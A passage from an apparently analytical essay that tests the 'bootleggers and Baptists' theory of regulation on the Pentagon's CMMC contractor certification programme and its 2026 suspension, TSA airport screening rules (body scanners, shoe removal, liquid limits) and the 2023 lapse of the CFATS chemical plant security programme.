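Congress started the process with a 2019 law requiring the Department to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors by February 2020 (Federal Register, 2024). The Department reached an agreement with the new accreditation body in March 2020 and issued an interim rule that September. The original plan would eventually have required every contractor and subcontractor, including those holding only the least sensitive data, to pass a third-party assessment. Companies and individuals began training as assessors, consultants and instructors, expecting tens of thousands of customers.

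Small businesses make up about three-quarters of defence contractors, and many objected to the plan's complexity and the cost of outside assessment. In November 2021 the Department announced a simpler version that let contractors at Level 1 and some at Level 2 assess themselves. Singh (2026), in a guide for chief executives, estimates that about 76,000 of 220,000 companies would still need outside certification. If that is roughly right, the revision removed about two-thirds of the assessors' potential customers, most of whom had not yet paid for anything.

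The assessors then waited about three years while the Department turned the simpler version into a regulation, which it completed in October 2024. A second regulation, which put the requirements into contracts, took effect on 10 November 2025. That began Phase 1, which relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 was to introduce third-party certification at Level 2 a year later, and two more phases were to follow.

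The assessors wanted the programme to go ahead, but there are simpler explanations for its revival. The law still required a framework, and nobody had fixed the problem that the inspector general had found. Hackers were still trying to steal contractors' data. The Department described the damage in a 2024 strategy, and US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that foreign governments were targeting these companies. The 2021 revision had probably also reduced opposition for a while by excusing firms with the least sensitive data.

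The industry grew quickly once the regulations were final. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment companies and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 110 companies and 1,100 assessors, along with over 2,000 registered practitioners who help contractors prepare.

About 2,000 contractors had bought a Level 2 certification since early 2025, although the general requirement had not yet begun. Some were preparing early, but others had little choice. Host (2026) reported in *CMMC 2.0 for Small Businesses* that large contractors already required certification from their suppliers, as did big projects such as the Golden Dome missile shield.

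The programme had far too few assessors. If 76,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, assessors would have to complete about 25,000 a year, roughly twenty times the rate they had managed since early 2025. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who said the programme needed thousands of assessors rather than about a hundred. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028. In March 2026 GAO criticised the Department for not planning for a shortage. Officials had said they could waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

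A shortage of assessors lets the existing ones charge more, but in the Pentagon's programme it also gave opponents one of their best arguments, because contractors could lose business while waiting to be assessed.

### What certification costs

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2021 the Department put the cost of an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, excluding the cost of meeting the requirements. In July 2026 Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, cited a departmental estimate that Level 2 compliance costs an average of about $150,000 per contractor.

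The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), which represents small companies within the federal government, gave much higher figures. It said total costs could reach $593,800 for a small firm needing third-party assessment. Its Office of Advocacy had earlier complained that the Department's estimates were too low, according to NCMBC's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Small Business Impacts Roundtable* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses as a whole.

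The SBA also estimated that a small firm allowed to assess itself would spend about $388,600. On these figures, outside assessment and any extra preparation it requires account for only about a third of the $593,800. Most of the rest is spent on meeting the 110 requirements, which contractors must do with or without an assessor. The Cyber AB made the same point in its own defence. Its largest costs had included an outside company to manage its security and a special version of Microsoft's software, both of which it would have needed anyway. It had also paid for a practice assessment, which was a cost of being assessed.

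The SBA said that Phase 2 would have made more than 120,000 small businesses seek compliance through a system with only about 100 approved assessors. This exaggerates the demand for assessors, since the agency itself said that some of these businesses could have assessed themselves.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Department suspended Phase 2 and all later phases. Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026) said this had "essentially ended" the programme. Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, blamed the cost to small businesses. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, she linked the decision to the administration's plan to rebuild American industry, which needs more companies making weapons and faster production.

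Small contractors had been saying much the same. Callye Keen, who runs the manufacturer Kform, told visiting officials that every year the company had to choose between paying for compliance and buying a machine or hiring an engineer. IntelliGenesis had put off certification, hoping the Department would offer small firms a sliding scale, and went ahead only when it became clear that the Department would not.

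The law firm McGuireWoods warned in *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) that contractors still had to meet the security requirements during the suspension and could still face action under the False Claims Act. The Department said it would rely on self-assessments and some inspections by its own staff while a task force spent 60 days reviewing the programme.

The assessors defended the programme, though they presented their case as reform. The Cyber AB told the task force that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". In its *CMMC RFI Response* (2026), the assessment company Schellman began its summary of what it wanted with "Keep the program". Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026) shows that the company, which sells help with preparation and assessment, also sent comments.

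The Cyber AB offered several concessions, most of which would have kept assessors in work. It suggested the Department could abolish Level 1, where contractors assess themselves and assessors earn nothing. It suggested grants or tax credits to help small firms meet the requirements, which would move the cost to taxpayers without reducing demand for assessments. It also wanted to add simulated attacks on contractors' systems, partly funded by grants.

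Other proposals would have gone against the assessors' interests. The Cyber AB wanted to cut the minimum assessment team from three certified assessors to two, and to give credit for other accredited security certificates that a contractor already held. It also proposed dropping a government background check that delays new assessors by several months. That change would expose established assessment companies to more competition, but an accreditation body has less reason to object, since it would have more companies to accredit.

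Consultants had less to worry about, because contractors still had to meet the requirements. In *CMMC Is ‘Not Dead’ Despite Pause On Next Phase Of Requirements*, Alspach (2026) reports that executives at companies that manage other firms' IT said they were urging clients to keep preparing. This advice was legally sound and also good for their business.

The Department consulted the assessors. Davies met the Cyber AB's board and some assessment companies, and ISACA hosted an online session for the Department to collect views, which it advertised in *DoW CMMC Reform Task Force Input* (2026). But the task force members Davies listed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) included the SBA and the White House, and no representatives of the assessors.

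The Department received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said in September that over half supported the pause and some degree of reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. That figure is less informative than it seems, because the Cyber AB also said it wanted reform.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October. The Department of War's *About CMMC* page describes the programme as paused in Phase 1, with only self-assessments required. In *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026), Summit 7 does not expect the Department to finish any new regulation before the 2028 election.

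### How the programme fares on the four tests

The specialist assessment companies pass the dependence test. About 80% of assessment companies are small businesses, according to the Cyber AB, and they had to pay to meet the 110 requirements before they could earn anything. The Cyber AB warned that the industry could not survive another long wait for new rules. It had an incentive to exaggerate, but a small company with few other services would struggle to survive years without customers.

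The assessment companies stood to lose mostly future income. Even at $117,768 each, the top of the Department's range, the 2,000 certifications would have brought in about $235 million since early 2025, or roughly $2 million per company. At the same price, 25,000 assessments a year would bring in almost $3 billion.

Some companies in the business depended less on CMMC. Schellman, for example, says it assesses clients against more than 90 sets of standards. Consultants also depended less on the third-party requirement, since much of their work comes from security requirements that remain in force.

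The assessors clearly met the advocacy criterion in 2026, when they publicly defended the third-party requirement while the Department was deciding whether to keep it.

The assessors and consultants had few moral allies. Katie Arrington argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), but she had led the office that oversees the programme as the Department's chief information officer, so she was partly defending her old office's work. Leslie Beavers, another former official, also wanted contractors to be accountable, but thought that self-assessment combined with government scans of their public-facing systems might achieve most of this. The programme therefore passes the alliance test only weakly, since Beavers shared the assessors' aim but not their view that contractors needed to hire assessors.

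The programme's critics had a national-security argument too. Davies said that a check on a single day does not make a company secure, and that CMMC ignored factory machinery, which hackers can also attack. The SBA argued that the programme was driving away suppliers the armed forces needed. In Yandle's terms, the Baptists were divided, and a politician who wanted to suspend the rule had a respectable public reason to do so.

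The programme fails the effect test, because the Department suspended third-party certification despite the assessors' campaign. The 2021 revision is also evidence against the theory, since a young compliance industry lost most of its expected market. It is weaker evidence because a defeat counts against the theory only if the industry resisted, and the assessors' resistance is much clearer in 2026.

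This result looks surprising next to the invented example in which 50 auditors could out-organise 100,000 firms. Here about 110 assessment companies faced some 76,000 contractors, and the contractors won. One reason is that each contractor had perhaps $150,000 at stake, rather than $2,000 a year, which is enough to make a small company complain. The SBA also did the organising for the contractors, collecting their complaints through a telephone hotline and a tour of manufacturers and then taking them to the Pentagon.

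The timing probably mattered too, because fewer than 3% of the contractors thought to need outside certification had obtained it. A contractor that has paid for a certificate has some reason to want its competitors to pay too, so several years of Phase 2 might have given the assessors tens of thousands of allies. The Cyber AB asked the Department to preserve the value of existing certificates, but too few contractors held them to make much difference. The Department's chief information officer could also suspend the requirement without a vote in Congress.

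By the Department's own account, the threat was getting worse when the assessors failed to keep this rule in force. Davies said in September that cybersecurity was "vital" and that advanced AI was making attacks faster and larger than before. The case therefore can't show whether assessors could keep a rule in force after the threat had faded.

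## Airport screening: rules with and without equipment sellers behind them

Three US airport rules allow a comparison that the Pentagon's programme did not. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, uses body scanners that cost about $170,000 each. It also limits the liquids passengers can carry, and for almost two decades it made most of them take off their shoes. All three rules followed attempted bombings. Scanner makers had a lot to gain from the use of body scanners and nothing obvious from the shoe rule. They now market machines as the way to end the liquids limit.

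### The rush to buy body scanners

On 25 December 2009 a passenger tried to ignite explosive powder on a flight to Detroit. Metal detectors can't find powder, but body scanners can show objects of any material under clothing. Two companies supplied scanners to the TSA. Rapiscan's "backscatter" machines bounced weak X-rays off the body, while L-3 Communications' machines used radio waves. A week after the attempt, only 40 scanners were in use, at 19 US airports (Kindy, 2010, *Ex-Homeland Security chief head said to abuse public trust*).

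TSA had planned to buy 878 scanners, mostly for second checks on selected passengers. It raised the number to 1,800 and planned to use them for first checks where it could. At $170,000 each, the extra 922 machines would have brought the makers about $157 million, excluding maintenance. Lord (2010), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that it was unclear whether a scanner would have caught the Detroit device, and that TSA had not compared the plan's costs with its benefits. Staffing the extra machines could cost up to $2.4 billion over their lifetime.

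Schouten (2010), in *Body-scanner makers spent millions on lobbying*, reported that the scanner makers L-3 and Rapiscan spent $5.5 million and $440,000 respectively on lobbying in 2009. By November 2010 the US government had bought $39.7 million of scanners from L-3 and $41.2 million from Rapiscan. L-3's total is a poor measure of its lobbying on scanners, because the company was a large defence contractor and lobbied on nearly two dozen bills in 2010 alone.

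One of those bills came from Jason Chaffetz, a Republican congressman who wanted to stop TSA from using scanners as a first check. The House passed it by a wide margin in 2009. Linda Daschle, a former aviation official, lobbied against it for L-3, and it stalled in the Senate after the Detroit attempt. *Lobbying Report* (Daschle, 2011) still listed the bill among the subjects of her lobbying in the last three months of 2010.

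Michael Chertoff, homeland security secretary until early 2009, was probably more useful to the scanner makers than any lobbyist. After the attempted bombing, he called for more scanners in dozens of interviews. His consulting firm had a scanner maker as a client, which he disclosed on CNN when asked. FlyersRights, a passengers' group, accused him of abusing the public's trust.

The facts don't show that Chertoff changed his opinion for money. His department had ordered its first five scanners from Rapiscan in 2005, long before he had clients. Rapiscan said he had advised it for four months on matters other than aviation, and his spokeswoman said that nobody had paid him for his public statements. But Chaffetz recalled colleagues citing Chertoff's support as a reason not to challenge the scanners, and they may have treated him as a disinterested expert.

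### How a privacy rule removed one of the makers

The early scanners produced revealing images of passengers' bodies, and a TSA officer examined these images in a separate room. The American Civil Liberties Union urged Congress to ban the scanners' use as a first check on passengers. Another privacy group sued in July 2010 to suspend the programme, according to EPIC's *Whole Body Imaging Technology and Body Scanners*. The X-rays from Rapiscan's scanners also worried some scientists, although TSA and the Food and Drug Administration replied that the risk was minuscule. ProPublica found that TSA had skipped a required period of public comment before installing the machines. TSA did not publish its formal rule on scanners until March 2016, years after they had arrived in airports (Federal Register, 2016).

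Most of the public did not share these objections. The Congressional Research Service's *Airport Body Scanners* cites polls in which 75% to 80% of Americans supported the scanners. In 2012 Congress compromised by letting TSA keep the scanners but requiring each one to have software that marks suspicious objects on a generic outline of a person, so that nobody sees the passenger's body.

L-3's machines could run such software. Rapiscan could not produce it in time, even after TSA extended the deadline by a year to June 2013. TSA announced in *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* (2013) that Rapiscan would have to remove its machines at its own expense. Airports still had 174 of them, and TSA planned to install 60 from L-3, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *TSA ends contract with producer of body scanners*. The National Academies later confirmed that only scanners that used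 radio waves remained by June 2013.

L-3 gained from a rule that its rival could not meet, an extreme case of raising rivals' costs. The lobbying reports from 2010 are too early to show whether L-3 asked for the software requirement. The Intercept (2015) noted that Rapiscan had lobbied aggressively for its contract but lost it. One of Rapiscan's lobbyists took a job with the House subcommittee that oversees TSA's budget in 2015, which was too late to help with those machines.

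The industry did not get its big order either. GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) shows that TSA cut its planned total to 1,250 scanners in 2012 and then back to 878 in 2013. It did so partly because it had begun to give a lighter check to passengers it considered low-risk. By March 2014, TSA had installed about 740 scanners.

Even so, the scanners stayed, and the fleet grew again. TSA now has more than 1,000 made by Leidos, which took over L-3's scanner business, according to Defense Daily's *Leidos To Upgrade Airport Body Scanners With AI Technology*. In September 2025 TSA awarded a rival, Rohde & Schwarz, $23.3 million for body scanners and related services (SAM Daily, 2025). Maintenance can be worth far more than new machines. ASDNews' *Leidos Wins TSA Logistics Contract* (2025) describes an eight-year contract, worth up to $2.6 billion, for Leidos to maintain 12,000 pieces of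 screening equipment of all kinds at more than 430 sites.

### Nineteen years of taking off shoes

The rule requiring passengers to remove their shoes at checkpoints had no equipment seller behind it. In December 2001 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, and the government introduced the rule in 2006. The shoes went through X-ray machines that airports already had, so nobody needed to buy new equipment.

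In 2013 TSA let members of PreCheck, its scheme for travellers who pay a fee and pass a background check, keep their shoes on. Most other passengers had to take theirs off until 2025. PreCheck membership costs about $78 for five years, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). TSA had evidently decided that it could check members' shoes well enough while they were wearing them, or that few members were dangerous.

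Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the shoes-off rule on 8 July 2025. According to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), she said better technology and several layers of screening had made it unnecessary. One of those layers was REAL ID, a stricter standard for identity documents that TSA had begun enforcing in May, according to AARP. TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) also promised shorter waits and more "hospitality". Skift's *DHS Confirms New Airport Screening Policy* adds that Noem wanted faster checkpoints before the World Cup and the Olympics.

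The government said it ended mandatory shoe removal because it had become better at finding shoe bombs, not because fewer people wanted to make them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The rule ended at every airport at once, although Ali (2025), in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, noted that airports have different equipment. If technology had been the only obstacle, TSA could have ended the rule years earlier at the airports with the best machines.

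A simpler explanation for the long delay is that officials feared being blamed for another shoe bomb. Each passenger lost only a minute or so per flight, which was annoying but hardly worth organising over. The shoe rule could therefore last without anybody lobbying for it.

### Liquids: selling the end of a rule

The liquids limit also dates from 2006, when British authorities foiled a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives in drink bottles. TSA briefly banned liquids from hand luggage. About six weeks later, after government tests, it allowed containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres) that fit in one quart-size bag, as Katie Couric Media's *25 Years After 9/11, Airport Security Is Changing Once Again* recounts.

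Airports can now buy computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image of a bag. Software then checks the image for explosives, including liquid ones. This gives equipment makers a reason to want the limit on liquids lifted, provided that governments lift it by buying scanners.

Britain has moved fastest to relax its limits on liquids. Baker, in *The UK’s airport liquid rules for 2026*, reports that passengers at all UK airports can leave liquids in their bags during screening, and that some airports, including Heathrow, Edinburgh and Birmingham, allow containers of up to two litres. Heathrow dropped the old limit after a £1 billion upgrade, according to *Liquids Rules Are Finally Changing At Some Airports* (2026). The European Union has approved scanners that allow airports to drop the limit, but DW reports that each airport decides whether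 and when to do so, and that most did not yet have the machines.

The 3.4-ounce limit was still in force in the United States in September 2026. According to FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers*, TSA was considering letting PreCheck members carry full water bottles at some airports with newer scanners, but it lacked the money to do this nationwide, even in PreCheck lanes. An earlier report in The Spokesman-Review said officials were more likely to raise the limit than to abolish it.

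TSA has about half the CT scanners it needs. It had 1,162 at 296 airports in mid-2026, according to SlashGear's *Your Old Carry-On Might Not Work With The TSA's New Security Tech*, which mentions a $781.2 million contract for them. In 2024 the agency's head told Congress that it needed 2,263 and would not have them all until the 2042 financial year at expected funding, as Biometric Update reported. Airlines for America's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026) gives 2049, but the airlines' lobby seems to have swapped the dates for CT scanners and for machines that check identity documents.

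Makers of screening equipment formed a trade body, the Security Manufacturers Coalition, partly to press for government funding, according to Defense Daily. During the pandemic, the coalition wrote to the Senate about TSA's budget (Security Manufacturers Coalition, 2020). Defense Daily reports that it wanted about $3.7 billion of equipment funding sooner, and wanted Congress to stop using part of the passenger security fee to reduce the deficit. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Security Manufacturers Coalition* lists former congressional and homeland security officials among the lobbyists the coalition hired to work on a bill called the FASTER Act.

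Other businesses want the same money spent on scanners. The US Travel Association says $1 billion a year from the fee could equip every airport lane within five years and presents this as the way to end the liquids limit, according to Travel Agent Central's *U.S. Travel Pursues TSA Upgrades to End Carry-On Liquid Limits*. Airports and airlines also want the fee spent on security. AAAE's *House Passes TSA Bills to Strengthen Security and Improve Efficiency* reports that in July 2026 the House passed the SAFEGUARDS Act, which would set aside $250 million of fee revenue for checkpoint technology.

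Airports Council's *Airports Support SAFEGUARDS Act to Strengthen Aviation Security* (2026) shows the airports' trade body pushing for faster purchases of the technology that could end the liquids limit. Airport shops are the obvious businesses to defend the limit, because passengers who can't bring a drink through security may buy one afterwards, and airports share in that trade through the shops' rents. Airports may still care more about short queues than about drink sales.

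Scanner makers have reason to want the liquid limit lifted, but only at airports that buy their machines. If TSA dropped the limit without new machines, the makers would lose one of their best sales arguments. They benefit most if governments believe both that passengers hate the limit and that only a scanner can safely replace it. Once an airport allows large bottles, it can't go back to its old X-ray machines without bringing the limit back. The makers would then have a new requirement to defend, with regular income from maintenance and replacement.

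### Selling a way round the queue

PreCheck creates a different kind of interest, because the companies involved sell relief from screening rules rather than what the rules require. Private companies enrol travellers for TSA, and one of them, CLEAR, also sells its own membership, which lets travellers skip much of the queue for identity checks. This relief is worth less if the ordinary queue becomes quick and pleasant. Fortune (2025) raised this problem when TSA ended the shoe rule, since keeping one's shoes on had been one of PreCheck's attractions.

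No company that enrols travellers in PreCheck seems to have campaigned publicly for the shoe rule. The rule had already lasted seven years before anyone could pay for PreCheck to avoid it, so these companies' influence can't be why it survived that long. TSA ended the rule even though they had a commercial interest in keeping it.

TSA has since made PreCheck more attractive. The water-bottle plan is part of a set of new PreCheck lanes with facial recognition and 3D scanners, according to ABC11's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026). TSA also lets approved people without tickets accompany passengers to the gate at some airports, according to Associated Press' *TSA brings back gate access for some people without plane tickets* (2026). This service is free, but visitors must belong to PreCheck or a similar program.

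There are good reasons to try relaxing the liquids limit first for passengers who have passed a background check, but doing so would give enrolment companies a new stake in the limit, because members would pay for the right to carry water only while other passengers can't. If TSA later proposes to extend the relaxation to everyone, the companies' response will be a better test of the theory than anything they did about the shoe rule.

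PreCheck also hurt scanner makers, because the lighter checks it offered were one reason TSA cut its planned scanner purchases in 2012. Companies that profit from airport security can therefore have conflicting interests.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | In force in the US | Who gains from it | Did they defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body scanning | Since 2007, and widely as a first check since 2010 | Scanner makers and maintenance companies | Yes, against the Chaffetz bill |
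| Shoe removal | 2006 to July 2025 | PreCheck enrolment companies, indirectly, from 2013 | Apparently not |
| Liquids limit | Since 2006 | Airport shops, and enrolment companies if members get an exemption | Apparently not, and airports back the technology that could end it |

Body scanning is the only one of the three that clearly passes the advocacy test. L-3 lobbied against a bill to restrict it after the House had passed the bill. The evidence that the makers depended on scanning is weaker, since scanners were a sideline for L-3, and Rapiscan also sold equipment for border security and the armed forces. Much of the money TSA spent on scanning went to its own staff. The Congressional Research Service put the cost of each scanner at roughly $655,000 a year, several times the one-off price paid to the maker.

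The alliance test gives a mixed result. The 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that TSA give priority to finding explosives on passengers, and most of the public accepted scanners as a way to do it. But organised moral campaigners, such as civil liberties groups, opposed them. Chertoff made the public-safety case most prominently, but he can't count as an independent Baptist because of his firm's client.

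There is also no good evidence that the makers' lobbying had an effect. The Chaffetz bill failed after a man tried to blow up an airliner, and that attempt might have been enough to stop it without L-3's lobbying. US authorities discovered a similar plot in Yemen in May 2012, so there was little reason to think the danger had passed. TSA also abandoned equipment that had a seller behind it. It bought 207 "puffer" machines, which blew air at passengers to dislodge traces of explosive, and stopped installing them when they proved unreliable.

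The shoe rule lasted nineteen years, which is a problem for Smith and Yandle's claim that a regulation needs both bootleggers and Baptists to endure. The rule has ended while body scanning continues, and a defender of the claim could point to that difference, but body scanning will not have been a widespread first check for nineteen years until 2029.

These cases show that a rule can last a long time without a compliance industry, but not how much difference an industry makes. All three rules come from one agency, whose officials would fear blame for dropping any of them. The rules also differ in how much they cost to end. TSA could end the shoe rule with an announcement, but under its current approach it needs a CT scanner in every lane to lift the liquids limit everywhere. The difference between Heathrow and American airports also suggests that money matters. Both had the same limit and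 could buy similar scanners, but Heathrow completed its own upgrade, while TSA has to wait for Congress to pay.

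## Chemical plant security: a rule that lapsed although industry wanted it kept

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) was a US programme meant to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. Unlike the shoe rule, which TSA could keep for nineteen years without acting, CFATS rested on a law with an expiry date and would end unless Congress renewed it. In 2023 the chemical industry, the officials who ran the programme and all but one of the 410 House members who voted wanted it to continue, but it expired on 27 July after one senator objected to a quick vote.

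### What the plants had to do

Congress ordered the programme in a spending law for 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up that year. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) explains that the regulations listed more than 300 chemicals, including poisons, explosives and their ingredients. Any plant holding more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to report it. About 45,000 US sites handled hazardous chemicals in 2023, and CISA classed some 3,200 of them as high-risk. They included farm suppliers, paint makers and drug companies as well as chemical factories.

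CISA judged risk mainly by the amount and concentration of chemicals on site. It also sorted high-risk sites into tiers by scores for threat, vulnerability and the likely consequences of an attack, according to HSToday's *GAO*. Ports, water systems, nuclear plants and military sites were exempt because other federal security rules covered them.

Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards covering areas such as fencing, access, cybersecurity and staff training. Companies could choose how to meet each standard. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order a site to correct failings.

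Sites also had to run background checks on staff, and on visitors who entered sensitive areas without an escort. Companies could themselves check a person's identity, criminal record and right to work, but only the government can search its terrorist watch list. CISA began offering these searches to the riskiest sites in 2015 and extended them to the rest in 2019. By 2023 it was continuously checking about 500,000 people.

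Over eight years the searches identified 13 people on the watch list and cost the government about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 per match. It is hard to say whether that was good value, because a person on the list may not be planning an attack, and the checks may have discouraged others from applying for jobs.

### Who wanted it renewed

Trade groups and companies formed the CFATS Coalition in 2007 to lobby for the programme. In a March 2023 letter, the CFATS Coalition (2023) urged Congress to renew the programme for several years before there was any threat of a lapse. Fifteen trade groups signed it, including the American Chemistry Council, which represents large chemical makers, and groups for oil refiners, fertiliser producers, mining companies and explosives makers. Dow and BASF, two of the world's largest chemical companies, supported a five-year renewal.

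Security officials agreed. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the risk to communities grew with each day without renewal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023). The National Sheriffs' Association's *Emercency Services CFATS Letter to Members of Congress* (2023) is a joint appeal from sheriffs, emergency services and the chemical sector. Unions representing steelworkers, building workers and government employees also backed the programme.

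The inspectors had the most direct financial stake, but they worked for the government. A vice president of their union said he wasn't sure all of the about 100 inspectors would keep their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Unlike listed companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sites did not have to hire private auditors. Consultants and sellers of fences and cameras presumably earned something from the programme, but the companies that lobbied hardest for it were mostly the ones paying to comply.

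### Why companies defended a rule that cost them money

The coalition said in its March letter that its industries had spent millions of dollars and introduced thousands of security measures since 2007. Past spending on a fence, for example, is a reason to keep a rule if a new competitor could otherwise open without building one, or if another regulator might demand a different one. The spending alone is not a reason, because the company has the fence whether or not the rule survives.

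The CFATS Coalition's *Industry Urges House to Support Chemical Security* (2023) warned that the programme's end would invite a "patchwork of state and local regulations", or rules from federal agencies that knew nothing about terrorism. A company with plants in twenty states has an obvious interest in a single standard. On this view, the companies' alternative to CFATS was other regulation rather than none.

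They may have had the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in mind, since it already regulated chemical accidents. In 2024 the RMP Coalition, a group of trade associations, asked Congress to overturn an EPA rule on preventing such accidents, so industry's support for CFATS did not reflect a general liking for regulation.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky senator who blocked renewal, suspected the companies of supporting the programme to raise their rivals' costs. He said that large companies often like regulation because they can afford compliance staff and newcomers can't. The suspicion is reasonable, because Gary Peters, the Michigan senator leading the effort to renew the programme, warned that after a lapse new high-risk sites would have a cost advantage over existing ones, since they would not have to invest in extra security. But there is little evidence that the companies supported renewal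 for this reason. The trade groups represented small companies as well as large ones, and Paul named no business that the programme had kept out.

There is better evidence that the companies valued the programme itself. GAO interviewed six companies and three trade associations about three years after the lapse, and found that the loss of watch-list searches was their most significant security problem. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have little reason to miss a search that CISA ran for it. Companies also missed the inspectors. One told GAO that when an illegal campfire spread to its fence, its contact at CISA brought together the police, firefighters, social services and the railway that owned the land next door.

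GAO's sample was small, and all three associations had lobbied for the programme, so they had reason to stress what the country had lost. Even so, CFATS gave companies free advice and a security check they could not buy elsewhere. It was therefore not purely a compliance cost, which probably explains part of its popularity.

### How it expired

The House Homeland Security Committee took up a renewal bill on 12 July 2023, fifteen days before the deadline. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the late start on its Republican leaders' focus on border security. On 25 July the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension.

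The next day Peters asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which passes a bill immediately if no senator objects. Paul objected. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), he complained that the responsible committee had held no hearings on whether the programme worked. He also said the government could not afford it, insurers had made companies protect their plants long before 2001, and GAO had found much of the programme duplicative.

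Paul exaggerated GAO's finding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes in 2021 and found that six had some requirements that overlapped with it at certain sites. GAO also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some sites from CFATS.

Paul then offered to let the programme continue if the Senate also passed his bill requiring the government to check every new legislative proposal for duplication. Peters refused because other committees had concerns about that bill and he thought it needed more work. Talks continued the next day but failed, and senators left for a break of more than a month.

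Paul's best argument was that the programme had already done its job. He told Bloomberg Government that companies had had 20 years to strengthen their sites and would not now tear down their fences, and that "nobody will notice" the lapse. The American Chemistry Council's *CFATS Fact Sheet Congress Must Act to Save Chemical Security Program* cites a 60% increase in security measures at regulated sites, based on a DHS analysis. The council presented this as a reason to keep the programme, but it also fits Paul's view that the programme had already delivered most of its benefit.

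He was not arguing that terrorists had lost interest in chemicals. The officials responsible still thought the danger was serious, and nobody had formally lowered the threat assessment, so the rule did not lapse because the danger had faded.

### What happened afterwards

CISA could no longer require sites to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. CISA counted about 160 missed inspections and 9,000 names not checked against the watch list for each month without the programme (Chemical Facility Security News, *CFATS Lapse Impacts*, 2023). The inspectors moved to ChemLock, a voluntary scheme that CISA had started in 2021 to give companies free assessments and training.

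Some companies said they would carry on as before. Quartz reported that Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, would keep its security plans, but also reported a worry that companies under more financial pressure might not. Paul may have been right about the fences, but CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security, and GAO found the old inspection records too unreliable to use. He was wrong that nobody would notice, since companies complained immediately about losing the watch-list searches.

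Supporters spent the next year trying to revive the programme by attaching it to other bills, but failed. SOCMA (2024), a trade group for specialty chemical makers, joined a letter listing amendments to five bills, on defence, homeland security, the interior department, aid to Israel and aviation. The American Chemistry Council's *Industry & Labor Urge House Leadership to Add CFATS Amendment to NDAA* (2024) shows chemical companies and building unions jointly asking for a vote on the defence amendment, and mentions thousands of letters to Congress from around the country.

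Paul became chair of the Senate committee responsible for CFATS in January 2025. In *CFATS is dead*, Coyle concluded that Congress would not renew the program and advised supporters to save ChemLock instead. Saving ChemLock soon became difficult too, as CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, amid wider cuts to the federal workforce. The agency stopped most of ChemLock's site visits, and Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes a budget proposal that would end ChemLock.

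Congress had still not restored the programme in September 2026, when GAO recommended that CISA at least let companies voluntarily submit names for watch-list searches. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and cost problems. Congress has apparently not restored the programme since.

### Why so much support was not enough

The case easily passes the advocacy and alliance tests. Industry lobbied for the programme before and after the deadline, and sheriffs and security officials also argued that it protected the public. Dependence is much weaker, because the programme mostly cost companies money rather than earning them any, and the people whose jobs depended on it were civil servants. The coalition fails the effect test because the rule lapsed despite its support.

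The lapse counts against the broader suspicion that a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists is enough to keep a rule in force. It is consistent with Smith and Yandle's claim that a lasting regulation needs both groups, since both could be necessary without being sufficient.

The expiry date made the coalition's job much harder because keeping the rule meant getting a new law through Congress, where opponents can stop a bill at any of many points. Had the rule been permanent, the coalition would only have had to block a repeal, and it could have done so at any of those same points. The liquor stores in Sharp County had this easier task, since the county would stay dry unless its voters changed the law.

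Congress extended the programme four times before it lapsed, and the 2020 extension is the best evidence that the coalition had influence. The Trump administration had proposed eliminating the programme that year, but the Senate passed a three-year extension, as Security Magazine's *US Senate passes bill to extend CFATS* (2020) reports, and the American Chemistry Council welcomed the result. This evidence is not conclusive, because Congress often ignores cuts that presidents propose, and senators from both parties favoured the programme for security reasons of their own.

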